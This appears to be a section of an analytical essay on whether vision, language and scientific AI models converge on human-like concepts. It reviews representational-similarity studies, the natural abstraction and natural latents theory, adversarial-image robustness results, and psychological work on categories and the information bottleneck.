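Among 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%. In such a small collection, two models may share a neighbour because nothing better is available. In an example from Koepke and colleagues, both models might match a photograph of a car to the only other car in a small collection. In a large one, the vision model can match it to a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model matches it to a caption that mentions the same make.

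To test this, they kept *k* fixed and compared one vision model, DINOv2, with one language model, OpenLLaMA, on larger and larger collections.

| Collection | Score with one neighbour | Score with ten neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 Wikipedia images | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million web images | 0.001 | 0.008 |

On average, the models shared 1.35 of their ten nearest neighbours in the small collection and 0.08 in the large one. The lower figure is still far above chance, which is almost zero for 15 million images. The two collections come from different sources, but agreement fell similarly within Wikipedia as the collection grew to a million images. When only the single nearest neighbour was compared, the Wikipedia score fell by a factor of 50, whereas the score for two language models or two vision models fell by at most half.

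Poor captions don't explain the fall. Koepke and colleagues replaced the captions of the million images with descriptions of about 500 words, which raised the scores at every size but did not stop the decline. The pattern also held when they chose the best layers again for each collection and when they used other models.

The score held steady when the neighbourhood grew in proportion to the collection, always containing the closest 1% of images, or 10,000 in a collection of a million. At this width, stronger language models also agreed more with vision models, but this trend disappeared when Koepke and colleagues looked at only the closest ten of the million. The rise in agreement that Huh and colleagues observed therefore concerned broad neighbourhoods.

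Shi and colleagues reply that the fall is at least partly due to a change of scale. In a larger collection, the tenth-nearest neighbour is closer, so the same score depends on finer distinctions. They repeated the experiment on collections of 256 to 16,384 images, and their results give a rough estimate of how each doubling changed the score.

| Pair of models | Effect of doubling the collection |
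|---|---|
| Same language model, trained from different random starting values | Falls by 1% |
| Two vision models | Falls by 14% |
| Vision model and language model | Falls by 33% |
| Unrelated models | Falls by 50% |

Adding more images doesn't make the models less alike, since the models stay the same. But the point about scale also supports the substance of Koepke and colleagues' claim. Two separately trained copies of one language model still agree at the finer scale, so such agreement is possible, and vision and language models mostly lack it.

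The consequence for human concepts depends on how broad those concepts are. If 1% of a collection shows birds, a neighbourhood covering 1% of the collection can hold exactly those birds. Two models could then agree quite well about "bird" while disagreeing about which birds are most alike. They could also agree on a group of the same size that mixes birds with other things, because the score doesn't depend on what the shared neighbours are.

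### Agreement within categories

Koepke and colleagues looked more directly at grain with ImageNet, a set of photographs that people have sorted into 1,000 categories. They gave the photographs to vision models and long descriptions of them to language models. They then compared how each pair of models ranked all pairs of items from most to least alike, using an ordering score. This score is a rank correlation that equals 1 when the rankings are identical.

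Even two good vision models don't agree perfectly, so their agreement gives a realistic ceiling for these scores. DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 reached about 0.82, and models from the same family about 0.95. Agreement between vision and language models was only 51% to 58% of the vision ceiling. Longer descriptions increased agreement up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words, and then made little difference.

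Koepke and colleagues summarise their results as showing that models agree on coarse categories but organise fine structure differently, though some of their figures fit this summary less well. When they averaged each category into a single point and compared only those points, vision and language models scored 0.79. That is 84% of the ceiling, which is the 0.94 scored by the least similar pair of vision models. When they compared the photographs within each category separately, agreement was 77% to 85% of the ceiling for that comparison. Relative to these ceilings, the models on this test do not agree much better about categories than about what lies inside them.

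Koepke and colleagues provide better support with a test that simplified the vectors. They first kept only the few directions along which the items vary most, then added the others step by step. Agreement between vision and language models was highest with three directions, at 0.75, and fell to 0.55 with all of them. Each model's own ranking depended on the added directions, so they were not noise. Agreement fell much less when the researchers used category averages instead of individual photographs. The disagreement therefore seems to come mostly from how models arrange individual items.

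But the models probably share more than three directions. Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, ran a similar test with the neighbour score on the Wikipedia images. About 100 dimensions, out of the thousands that the language models use, captured most of the agreement, which collapsed under stronger compression. A few broad contrasts may be enough to rank most pairs of items correctly, while finding the closest 1% takes more detail.

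### Whether stronger models still agree more

Premise 1 concerns a trend, so it matters whether recent models continue it. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models to see whether the newer ones fell on the line fitted to the original study's models. The trend partly continued when capability was measured by two tests of ordinary language prediction and common sense, but it levelled off on four tests of knowledge and reasoning. On those four, the old line predicted the newer models' agreement worse than their average would have. Koepke and colleagues give more weight to these four tests because the other two, which are older, are becoming too easy to separate recent models.

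Herbst and colleagues suspected that the Wikipedia captions were a problem because they are short and often say little about what the image shows. They measured how closely 21 language models agreed with the vision model DINOv3 on several collections of captioned images, then correlated that agreement with the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with DOCCI, a collection with careful descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model had shortened the DOCCI descriptions to about a tenth of their length, so clarity seems to matter more than length. Agreement also correlated strongly with scores on a test of science questions, but not with scores on a test of mathematical word problems. Herbst and colleagues suggest that agreement with vision models is related more to knowledge of the world than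 to general capability.

Both findings can be true. Koepke and colleagues asked whether the newest models continue the earlier trend, while Herbst and colleagues calculated one correlation across older and newer models, which can stay high even if the newest models have levelled off. Herbst and colleagues also used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so their result applies only to broad neighbourhoods.

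Their study found more agreement than the original experiment when it used collections with good captions. The best vision and language models scored above 0.3, or about three shared neighbours out of ten. This was higher than the score between the image and text halves of CLIP, which had trained on matching images and captions. Models that take the same kind of input scored about 0.5. Part of the gap between the original experiment's score of 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 therefore came from the captions, and part from differences that exist even between two vision models.

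High agreement between models of the same kind need not come from learning, though. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models, with random weights, were more alike than trained ones. The trained models were most alike in the layers that process the input and on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. If these results hold more widely, similarity between two language models is weak evidence that both have understood something correctly.

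### Equal outputs, different internals

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) challenges the idea that sufficiently capable models must converge because there is only one way to get everything right. It compares pairs of small networks that produce the same picture but represent it differently internally.

Each network in the study draws a single image. It takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it on every position produces the whole picture. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every possible input. Each internal neuron also produces a value at every position, so its behaviour can be displayed as an image too.

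Kumar and colleagues took a skull-drawing network from Picbreeder, a project in which people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. They rewrote the network in a standard layered form without changing what it computes. They then used stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error, to train another network to draw the same skull. The two networks' outputs matched, but their internal neurons looked radically different.

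Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. Fractured means the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces. Entangled means things that should vary separately affect each other. In an image generator, for instance, the neurons that change a person's hair colour might also change the leaves in the background. The bred networks came closer to a unified and factored representation, in which each regularity has its own mechanism. Varying a single weight was much more likely to change just one meaningful aspect of the picture in the bred networks than in the trained one.

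The study shows that two networks can perform identically on every possible input and still differ internally. It is weaker evidence on whether ordinary AI models converge, because the two networks came from very different processes, while most large models come from similar ones. Each network also learned only one picture, whereas Huh and colleagues argue that convergence comes from having to do many tasks. Kumar and colleagues call the setting a toy domain and offer their claim about large models as a hypothesis.

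The hypothesis would matter for human concepts even if all large models converged. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a later paper on the same distinction, argues that most current learning methods tend to produce fractured representations because unified ones are rare among the possible solutions to a problem. If so, models could become alike in having fractured representations. Each model might then represent "bird" as several separate pieces that operate in different contexts. A similarity table could still place all the birds together, but someone who changed one piece to alter how a model treats birds would miss the others.

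### What premise 1 can bear

Vision and language models agree far more than chance would predict on which items belong to the same broad neighbourhood, and this part of premise 1 is well supported. Among the models Huh and colleagues tested, this agreement increased with capability, even after correction for chance. It is less certain that agreement keeps increasing in the newest models, because the result depends on the captions and capability test used. The effect of clipping is also a reason for caution about any single trend.

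Whole similarity tables from vision and language models can match quite well when the captions are good, but whether they match better as models improve depends on a disputed correction. Vision and language models agree little on exact distances or on the closest few neighbours in a large collection, and no study has established that this agreement is growing. Models that take the same kind of input agree much better on these finer measures.

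Convergence among models therefore best supports an argument about human concepts at roughly the level of "bird" or "vehicle". It gives much less support for the distinction between a sparrow and a finch, or between persuading and manipulating, where cases on either side may lie close together. None of these experiments tested abstract distinctions like the last one, because they all needed items that a camera can record.

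## Whether the world or the training explains the agreement

According to Premise 2, models agree because of the structure of the world. If the world can be summarized well in only a limited number of ways, any capable learner should find them, whether it is a person, a network that learns from photographs or a network that learns from signals no person can sense. But models might also agree because people train them in similar ways on similar material. Both causes could contribute, and they are hard to separate because almost every model has learned from photographs and text that people made.

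### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, set out the case for the world in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He divides the hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself contains everything about it that matters far away.
- Convergence: a wide variety of learners come to use approximately the same summaries.
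- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.

Together, convergence and human-compatibility would supply most of premises 2 and 3.

One of Wentworth's examples is a gear, which consists of a huge number of jostling atoms. Anyone who wants to predict the rest of the gearbox needs only one number, the gear's angle of rotation. His explanation is that noise and chaos destroy the other information. If balls bounce around a closed box without losing energy, tiny uncertainties about their starting positions grow until nobody can say where they are, but the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same. Any outside observer who wants to predict the box's later behaviour has only these quantities to work with.

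The success of science is some evidence for abstractability. Countless things might affect how fast a sled slides down a hill, but an experimenter who controls about a dozen of them gets consistent results. Wentworth argues, in a short summary of the hypothesis, that science could not work as it does unless controlling a few variables were often enough.

How much information survives depends on the distance, though. From across a room, you can see a gear turning but not a scratch on one of its teeth. A mechanic with a magnifying glass sees both, and an astronomer in another galaxy sees neither. Each has a natural summary of the gear, but the level of detail differs. People share a rough idea of the relevant distance because they have similar bodies and reach, but a machine with other sensors might not share it.

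### Natural latents

The hypothesis needs a precise account of what makes a summary good. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give one in terms of latent variables, which a learner infers rather than observes directly. They imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different latents. They then ask when Alice can be sure that her latent can be translated into Bob's terms.

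The answer involves two conditions. A latent *M* satisfies mediation if the observations are independent once you know it:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *M*) = P(*X*₁ | *M*) P(*X*₂ | *M*).

Anything the two observations have in common must therefore go through *M*. A latent *R* satisfies redundancy if you can work it out from either observation alone:

*R* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

The colour of a bicycle is redundant in this sense, because you can tell it from any small patch of the frame in a photograph. A natural latent is a variable that satisfies both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. You can find the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, you can learn nothing more about the molecules in one chunk by examining those in a distant chunk.

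Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that a mediator always determines a redundant variable. The exact case has a short proof. Given *M*, the two observations are independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are too. But both equal *R*, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it has no uncertainty left, so *M* determines *R*.

If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent determines hers as long as his mediates. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, and the two learners have the same concept under different labels.

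Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version with errors. Let *ε*ₘ measure how far the observations fall short of independence given *M*, and let *ε*ᵣ be the uncertainty about *R* that remains after seeing one observation. Then the uncertainty about *R* that remains after learning *M* is at most

*ε*ₘ + 2*ε*ᵣ.

### The biased coin

Someone flips a coin 1,000 times without knowing its bias towards heads. Once they know the bias, the first 500 flips give them no more information about the other 500, so the bias mediates between the two halves. Either half is also enough to estimate the bias fairly precisely. For a roughly fair coin, the standard error from 500 flips is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 0.02. The bias is therefore an approximate natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point with 1,000 rolls of a die, split into two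 halves.

The approximation affects how finely a learner can distinguish biases. With 500 flips in each half, a learner can distinguish a bias of 0.6 from one of 0.7, but not from one of 0.61. The standard error would be about 0.22 with only five flips in each half, and about 0.002 with 50,000. More evidence in each part justifies finer distinctions, and the coin doesn't determine how much evidence a learner should have.

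Wentworth and Lorell test the theorem numerically with an example in which Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. She initially considers every possible bias equally likely, so her uncertainty about which side wins the first batch is about one bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. If she has seen only the second batch, her uncertainty about the first batch's winner is 0.058 bits on average. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, so the theorem guarantees that someone who knows only the bias has at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about that winner. The bound is close to zero because most coins are biased enough for the same side to win both batches.

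### What the theorem leaves open

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only a natural latent gives Alice her guarantee. The proof uses a learner with no theory. Suppose Bob memorises the first 500 flips. His list counts as a mediator, because once you know the first half, you can learn nothing more about it from the second half. For Alice's latent to be a function of anything Bob might use, she must be able to work it out from this list, and equally well from a list of the second half, which is the redundancy condition.

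Bob's list meets the guarantee because it determines the bias to within a small error, but Bob has no concept of bias. The theorem concerns what someone could calculate from a learner's latents, which may differ from what the learner uses.

The calculation could even be impossible in practice. Some ways of scrambling a message preserve all its information but would take impossibly long to undo. Critics of Wentworth's research programme raised this problem in 2023, and it applies to the newer theorem too, because the theorem's measure of information ignores the computation needed to extract it. A network could therefore contain the concept "bird" in this sense without there being any practical way to find it.

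Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect learners to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest mediating variable, so a system that must predict one thing from another with limited memory or bandwidth will tend to represent it. It is also the largest redundant variable, so it suits a system that cannot rely on any single input. They present this expectation as intuitive and do not prove it.

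They also point out that a natural latent doesn't always exist. A toy world with four equally common animals shows what this means for everyday categories.

| Animal | Mouth | Feet | Covering | Young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck | flat bill | webbed | feathers | from eggs |
| Hawk | hooked beak | talons | feathers | from eggs |
| Cat | fangs | paws | hair | born live |
| Horse | grinding teeth | hooves | hair | born live |

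Suppose a learner observes only the mouths and feet of ducks, hawks, cats and horses. Either feature identifies the animal, and once you know the animal, neither feature tells you anything more about the other. The natural latent is therefore the division into these four animals. "Bird" is redundant, since either feature alone is enough to recognize a bird, but it doesn't mediate between the features. Half the birds have flat bills and the same half have webbed feet, whereas only a quarter would have both if the features were independent among birds.

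Now suppose the learner observes only each animal's covering and how its young arrive. Either feature shows whether the animal is a bird, and neither varies among birds, so "bird" is now the natural latent. The natural grain has changed with the learner's choice of what to observe, even though the animals are the same.

The theorem still gives human categories some support. Because you can tell a bird from its mouth alone or its feet alone, any latent that explains how mouths and feet go together must determine which animals are birds. A machine that divides animals much more finely than people do would still have the human category, as a set of smaller categories that could be merged. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect finer machine concepts to preserve human ones.

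The natural latents argument works only for concepts that a learner can recover from each of several separate parts of the world. A learner can't recover "pet" from a cat's teeth or paws, because neither shows whether anyone owns the cat. "Three" is a harder case, because if a rug, a sweater and a bottle are lying on the floor, no single one of them shows that there are three things. Other parts might make these concepts redundant, and a collar and a food bowl would help with "pet", but someone has to find such parts and show that the concept can be recovered from each. Wentworth and Lorell leave open which words refer to natural latents.

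The choice of parts is a problem even in simple physics, because it can determine whether information is redundant. Suppose two particles on a line are always on the same side of zero, either both near 1 or both near −1. Each particle's position reveals the side, so the side is redundant. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by its midpoint and the distance between the particles. Only the midpoint reveals the side, so the side is no longer redundant, although the particles haven't changed.

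Defenders of the hypothesis answer that physical influence is local, so the obvious parts are pieces of matter in different places, and a description that mixes distant places is artificial. This answer works well for gases and gears. It is less convincing for midpoints, which physicists use all the time, and it doesn't identify the parts of a promise or an insult.

Wentworth always presented the hypothesis as one that needs testing. He planned to simulate physical systems in detail, calculate which information survives at a distance, and check whether people recognise the results as familiar concepts. He also planned to train various learners in environments with known abstractions to see which of those abstractions they learn. In 2023, critics complained that several years of theory had not yet led to a major experiment. Most of the evidence on the dispute has come from people studying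 other questions.

### The convergent abstraction hypothesis

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, accepts that learners often converge but proposes a more modest explanation. It compares abstractions with the bodies of sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins. These animals look alike despite having very different ancestors, because all of them had to move fast through water without wasting energy. Their shape also depends on having a spine, since squid hunt in the same water without one and look very different.

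On this view, learners form similar abstractions when they have similar data, face similar pressures and have a limited range of solutions. The most general pressure is to save memory and computation. Describing an apple atom by atom would take roughly 10²⁵ numbers, but describing it as a single object takes only a few, such as its position and momentum. Almost any system that models the physical world should therefore represent objects. For other concepts, learners need to share more than physics. The essay illustrates this with the question of what visiting aliens would have in common with people.

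| What the aliens share with people | Concepts they would probably share |
|---|---|
| The same physics | Arithmetic, geometry, approximate objects, cause and effect |
| Also a similar size and similar surroundings | Solids, liquids, containers, paths, tools, obstacles |
| Also data from human life | Apples, chairs, money, smiles, promises |

This makes premise 2 a matter of degree. The world may explain why models represent solid objects, while human data may explain why they represent money. Existing language and vision models share all three conditions with people, so finding the concept "chair" in all of them doesn't show which condition produced it.

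The two hypotheses overlap, because natural latents would be one source of convergence in either case. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* makes the weaker claim, which needs less evidence. But it also gives less reason to expect agreement to last, because concepts that learners share only under particular conditions could diverge when those conditions change.

### Adversarial images

The essay's main example of such a condition comes from image classifiers. An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. For example, the classifier might confidently label a photograph "toaster" when it still looks like an apple to a person. In the standard test, colour values run from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each by at most 8.

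Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, attribute these errors to a mismatch between how people classify images and how machines learn to classify them. People and classifiers agree on most photographs, and ordinary tests measure only this agreement, while an attacker searches for cases where they disagree. If a concept includes its boundary, the classifier's "apple" is a different concept from the human one, even though the two give the same answer for most photographs.

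Fort and Lakshminarayanan also note that an image designed to fool one model often fools others, including models with different architectures, but doesn't fool people to a comparable degree. This is direct evidence that models can share something with one another that they don't share with people. Their agreement on these images can't come from there being only one good way to recognise an apple, because people recognise apples without making the same mistakes.

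Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence based on human vision. People see an object at many distances and levels of blur, and their eyes constantly make tiny movements. The new classifier therefore receives several copies of each image at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, with random noise and small shifts added. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also found that when an attack makes the final layer classify a dog as a car, earlier layers can still classify it as a dog, so the classifier combines the predictions of several layers.

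They reported that, under a standard set of attacks, the classifier still labelled about 72% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a data set with ten categories, and about 48% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. The attacks also looked more meaningful. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes one that turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and using the white of the cloud as snow. Another turned an elephant into a dinosaur by colouring it green and giving it spikes. The essay concludes that human-like visual concepts are convergent, provided the architecture has to deal with many scales at once.

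That conclusion needs revising. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its published code and tested it against attacks designed for it.

| Share of images classified correctly | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89% | 64% |
| Standard attacks | 62% | 48% |
| Attacks designed for this defence | 11% | 14% |

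The standard attacks had failed because they work by following the direction in which small changes increase the classifier's error. The random noise and the way the defence combined its layers hid that direction. Zhang and colleagues averaged over many random versions, designed their images against a simpler variant of the classifier, and then used them on the real one. (An earlier version of their report contained a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. These figures come from the corrected version.)

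So the classifier's concepts still differ from people's after very small changes to the image. Some of the alterations Zhang and colleagues found look meaningful to people, but others don't. They point out that robust models often have interpretable weaknesses, but a model with interpretable weaknesses may not be robust. The corrected result removes the essay's best evidence that one change of architecture brings machine concepts close to human ones. It also strengthens the evidence for a mismatch, because a classifier designed to see more like a person had the same problem.

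This evidence isn't decisive against natural abstractions. The classifiers in these tests learned from small pictures with fixed labels, and a learner that also predicted how apples grow, roll and taste would have more reason to draw the boundary where people do. But a defender of the hypothesis has to explain why classifiers can recognize apples, which look like an ideal case, in ordinary photographs but fail under such small changes.

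### Whether the pressures are universal

A commenter on the *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* essay replied that the contrast with natural abstractions is less clear than it seems. In the commenter's view, the pressures that matter are to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently, and almost every learner faces both. If these pressures are enough to produce convergence, calling an abstraction convergent or natural makes little practical difference. The commenter accepted that a hypothesis requiring more shared conditions would be much weaker, and expected learners with different senses to share many abstractions and to have some of their own.

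The reply is persuasive for objects. Treating an apple as one object replaces an astronomical number of variables with a few, a simplification so large that even a careless learner would make it. The reply is weaker for categories that simplify far less, such as grouping apples with pears as fruit. Whether that grouping is worth making depends on what a learner needs to predict about an apple, which differs for a greengrocer, a botanist and a codling moth.

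Other commenters disagreed about whether shared clusters show anything about the world. Colours that form a tight cluster when described by their amounts of red, green and blue may be scattered when described by hue, saturation and lightness. If concepts are clusters, they seem to depend on which description a learner uses. A defender of natural abstractions answered that the theory relies on information rather than clusters, and that information stays the same under any reversible change of description.

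This is right as long as the change stays within one part, as when you measure a single particle's position in inches instead of centimetres. (The midpoint caused trouble because it combined two parts.) But similarity tables do depend on distances, so two networks could have the same natural latents and very different tables. They could also have similar tables for reasons unrelated to natural latents. The agreement that Huh and colleagues measured is therefore consistent with the natural abstraction hypothesis but doesn't directly test it.

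### Models of matter

A better test would use models whose training data contains few human categories. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It compares 59 models, most of them built for chemistry, materials science and biology. Some take molecules as strings of characters, some take the three-dimensional positions of atoms, and others take the sequences or shapes of proteins. The comparison also included three general language models, which received molecules as text. Many of the atomic models learned to predict energies and forces that physicists had calculated from quantum theory, so nobody had to sort their training examples into everyday categories.

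Edamadaka and colleagues compared the vectors from each model's last hidden layer, mainly using a version of CKA that counts only close neighbours. On this measure, agreement between models that read strings and models that take atomic positions was higher than any vision model had reached with a language model. Agreement between protein models that take sequences and those that take structures was almost twice that of the best string and atomic-position pairs for small molecules.

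The models agreed on small molecules because the strings contained most of the information about them. A string records which atoms are bonded to which, and the molecules in the test were close to their lowest-energy shapes. This resembles the idealised case in the proof by Huh and colleagues, where each record corresponds to exactly one event.

Models that predicted the energies of materials more accurately had representations more similar to those of the most accurate model. Despite their different designs, the models organised each data set along a similar number of dimensions, about five for small molecules near their resting shapes and about ten for a more varied collection of materials. This supports abstractability, because the models' vectors have room for many more dimensions, but it doesn't show that all the models use the same five or ten.

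MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well but represented them differently from other strong models. A model whose representations were more like the others' did much better on a more diverse chemical test. Edamadaka and colleagues think MACE-OFF had learned a solution specific to small molecules. If they are right, convergence depends on having to handle many kinds of molecule, as Huh and colleagues would predict. Either way, MACE-OFF shows that a model can be good at a narrow task without sharing the common representation.

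On materials like those in the training data, however, models with different architectures trained on the same data set were more alike than models with the same architecture trained on different data sets. For example, a model called eSEN was closer to EqV2, which has a different design but trained on the same materials, than to another eSEN trained on other materials. Weak models also differed more from one another than strong ones did. So the accurate models were converging, but their similarity still clearly depended on which data they had learned from.

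Edamadaka and colleagues then gave the models large, complex molecules unlike most of their training data. Almost all the models did badly, yet their representations contained nearly the same information. The representations had lost the features needed to tell these molecules apart, and the similarities that remained followed the models' architectures. Across models, the molecules' close neighbours matched less than before, while the overall layouts of the representations matched more.

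Shared ignorance can therefore look like convergence. Two people who know nothing about wine may agree perfectly by sorting every bottle into red or white, while two experts disagree about the region. Shared ignorance may also explain why the language models were most alike on problems they failed. A researcher has to check that models represent the world's structure in enough detail to make good predictions before treating their agreement as a sign that they have found it.

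The study's evidence on premise 2 is mixed. Strong models of matter do become more alike without human category words to guide them, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. But the data set influences the models too strongly for the world alone to explain their similarities, and Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that current models don't yet capture universal structure. The study also doesn't address human-compatibility, because it didn't test whether the shared dimensions match concepts that chemists use, such as acidity or a type of bond.

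### The objection from human-made data

Human choices shaped even these models' training data. People decided which materials to simulate and which approximations of quantum theory to use. A critic can extend the objection to every data set. Satellites photograph places that someone thought worth photographing, at a resolution someone chose. Medical scans reflect what doctors look for, and pictures of proteins come from the few techniques that can produce them. Adding more data sets exposes models to more of the world, but still only through what people chose to measure and the methods they had.

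The formal argument of Huh and colleagues shows how such choices could create agreement. In the earlier example, nests and robins had a PMI of ln 4, or 1.39. Now suppose photographers like to photograph robins at their nests, so the two appear together twice as often, though each is as common as before. The PMI rises to ln 8, or 2.08. Every network that learned perfectly from these photographs would learn this same value, which partly reflects the photographers' preferences.

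But people don't invent what they choose to record. They choose which proteins to study, and their instruments limit what they can see, but they don't decide how a protein folds. Photographers may exaggerate how often robins sit on nests, but robins build nests whether or not anyone photographs them. The objection is strongest against exact similarities and frequencies, which selection easily changes, and weaker against the existence of a connection that appears in many kinds of record. The agreement that holds up best among vision and language models is also of this coarser kind.

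One could separate the causes by changing the human conditions one at a time. A camera that takes pictures at random places and times would remove the photographer's taste. Sonar or infrared would replace human vision, and a microscope would change the scale. If models trained under all these conditions still formed corresponding categories, shared human conditions would be a poor explanation for the agreement. If a category disappeared when the sensor changed, it would depend partly on the sensor. Comparing images with captions does only a little to separate the causes, because people took the photographs and wrote the captions.

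Different concepts would probably fare differently in such a test. "Solid object" should survive almost any change of data, because an object's parts stay together whatever instrument records them. "Bird" has a good chance among learners that observe whole animals, since feathers, wings and beaks occur together whether or not anyone photographs them. "Chair" depends on bodies that can sit, and "promise" depends almost entirely on people. A learner that had never encountered people or their records would have no reason to form the concept of a promise. A model that uses the concept as people do must therefore have learned it from them, and its use could stop matching theirs if its training moved away from what people say and do.

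## Why a shared similarity structure does not fix a set of concepts

Even if models converge because of the world rather than their training, Premise 3 still needs a step from a shared table of similarities to a shared set of categories. A similarity table contains no categories, and several different sets of categories can fit it equally well.

### One table, several groupings

Take six animals and the distances a system places between them, where a small number means that it treats two animals as alike.

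| | hawk | eagle | duck | swan | otter | seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hawk | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| eagle | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| duck | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| swan | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| otter | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| seal | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Anyone who wants categories from this table has to decide how far apart two members of a category may be.

| Largest distance within a group | Groups |
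|---|---|
| 0 | each animal alone |
| 1 | hawk, eagle / duck, swan / otter, seal |
| 3 | hawk, eagle, duck, swan / otter, seal |
| 3 | hawk, eagle / duck, swan, otter, seal |
| 5 | all six together |

As the limit rises, the groups grow from single animals to pairs to one large group. At a limit of 3, there are also two ways to group the animals, and neither is finer than the other. One separates birds from mammals, and the other separates birds of prey from animals that swim.

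If we swap the hawk with the otter and the eagle with the seal, every distance in the table stays the same, but the groups change from birds and mammals to swimmers and birds of prey. A rule that uses only the distances must therefore score the two groupings equally.

Real distances rarely tie so exactly. If ducks and swans were 3.2 from otters and seals instead of 3, most rules would pick out the birds. But the category would depend on a difference of 0.2, and vision and language models match much less closely in exact distances than in broad neighbourhoods. When two distances are nearly equal, two such models could easily differ on which is smaller.

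### Similar judgments, different names

People differ in this way too. In *Knowing versus Naming* (1999), the psychologist Barbara Malt and her colleagues showed photographs of 60 common containers to speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese. The three groups largely agreed on how similar the containers were to one another, but their languages grouped them differently by name. For example, Spanish speakers used several names for the objects that English speakers called bottles.

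Languages can differ in where they draw the boundaries between concepts as well as in how finely they divide them. English separates a chair, for one person, from a sofa, for several, while Chinese separates hard seats (*yizi*) from padded ones. A padded armchair is therefore grouped with the wooden chair in English and with the sofa in Chinese, though speakers of either language can see how it resembles both.

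A defender of premise 3 could reply that these speakers share their concepts and differ only in their labels. That is a reasonable way to use the word "concept", but it doesn't help someone who gives instructions. A person who asks for a bottle wants something that speakers of their language call a bottle, and a listener can't work out where that category ends just from how similar the containers are to each other. Containers are artifacts, though, and categories of living things might have firmer boundaries.

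### The basic level

In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) argued that the structure of the world itself favours categories at a certain level of generality, against the view that a child perceives a continuum and learns from language where to divide it. In one experiment, 200 students listed the attributes of objects at three levels, such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair. Pieces of furniture have few attributes in common. Chairs have many, and kitchen chairs share most of theirs with other chairs. The basic level, here "chair", is the most general level at which the members of a category still have many attributes in common.

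Rosch and her colleagues explained this with cue validity, the probability that something belongs to a category given that it has a certain attribute. An object with a seat and a back is very likely to be a chair, but much less likely to be a kitchen chair. They added up the cue validities of a category's attributes and argued that the total is highest at the basic level. "Furniture" scores lower because its members share few attributes, and "kitchen chair" scores lower because other chairs share many of its attributes. Other experiments in the study linked the same level to the shapes of objects, the movements people make when using them, and the names children learn earliest.

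The researchers had expected oak, trout and sparrow to be basic categories, but the students in the study treated tree, fish and bird as basic. Knowledge seems to be part of the reason. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) tested dog experts and bird experts, both inside and outside their own field. Inside it, the experts used specific names as often as basic ones, and sorted things into the specific categories just as fast. Both groups saw the same kinds of animals, so the level of category that works best depends on the person as well as the world.

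### Grain, capacity and purpose

There are two familiar explanations of why categories are useful: they serve an organism's purposes, and they store information efficiently. Corter and Gluck (1992) set out to connect the two. The information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, combines them in one formula. Let *X* be the item in front of a learner, *C* the category the learner puts it in, and *Y* whatever the learner needs to predict. The best categories are those that minimise

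*I*(*X*; *C*) − *β* *I*(*C*; *Y*).

*I*(*X*; *C*) is the number of bits the category carries about the item, which the learner tries to keep low, and *I*(*C*; *Y*) is the number of bits it carries about the thing to be predicted, which the learner tries to raise. The number *β* is the most extra bits about the item that a learner will store to gain one more bit about the thing to be predicted, so a learner with plenty of memory behaves as if *β* were high.

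Suppose there are four equally common animals: a duck, a hawk, an otter and a cat. A learner needs to predict whether an animal hatches from an egg and whether it will next turn up near water. The birds hatch from eggs and the mammals don't. Ducks and otters turn up near water three times out of four, and hawks and cats one time in four. Sorting birds from mammals removes one bit of uncertainty. Sorting ducks and otters from hawks and cats removes only 0.19 bits, because it leaves the learner fairly unsure whether any given animal will turn up near water.

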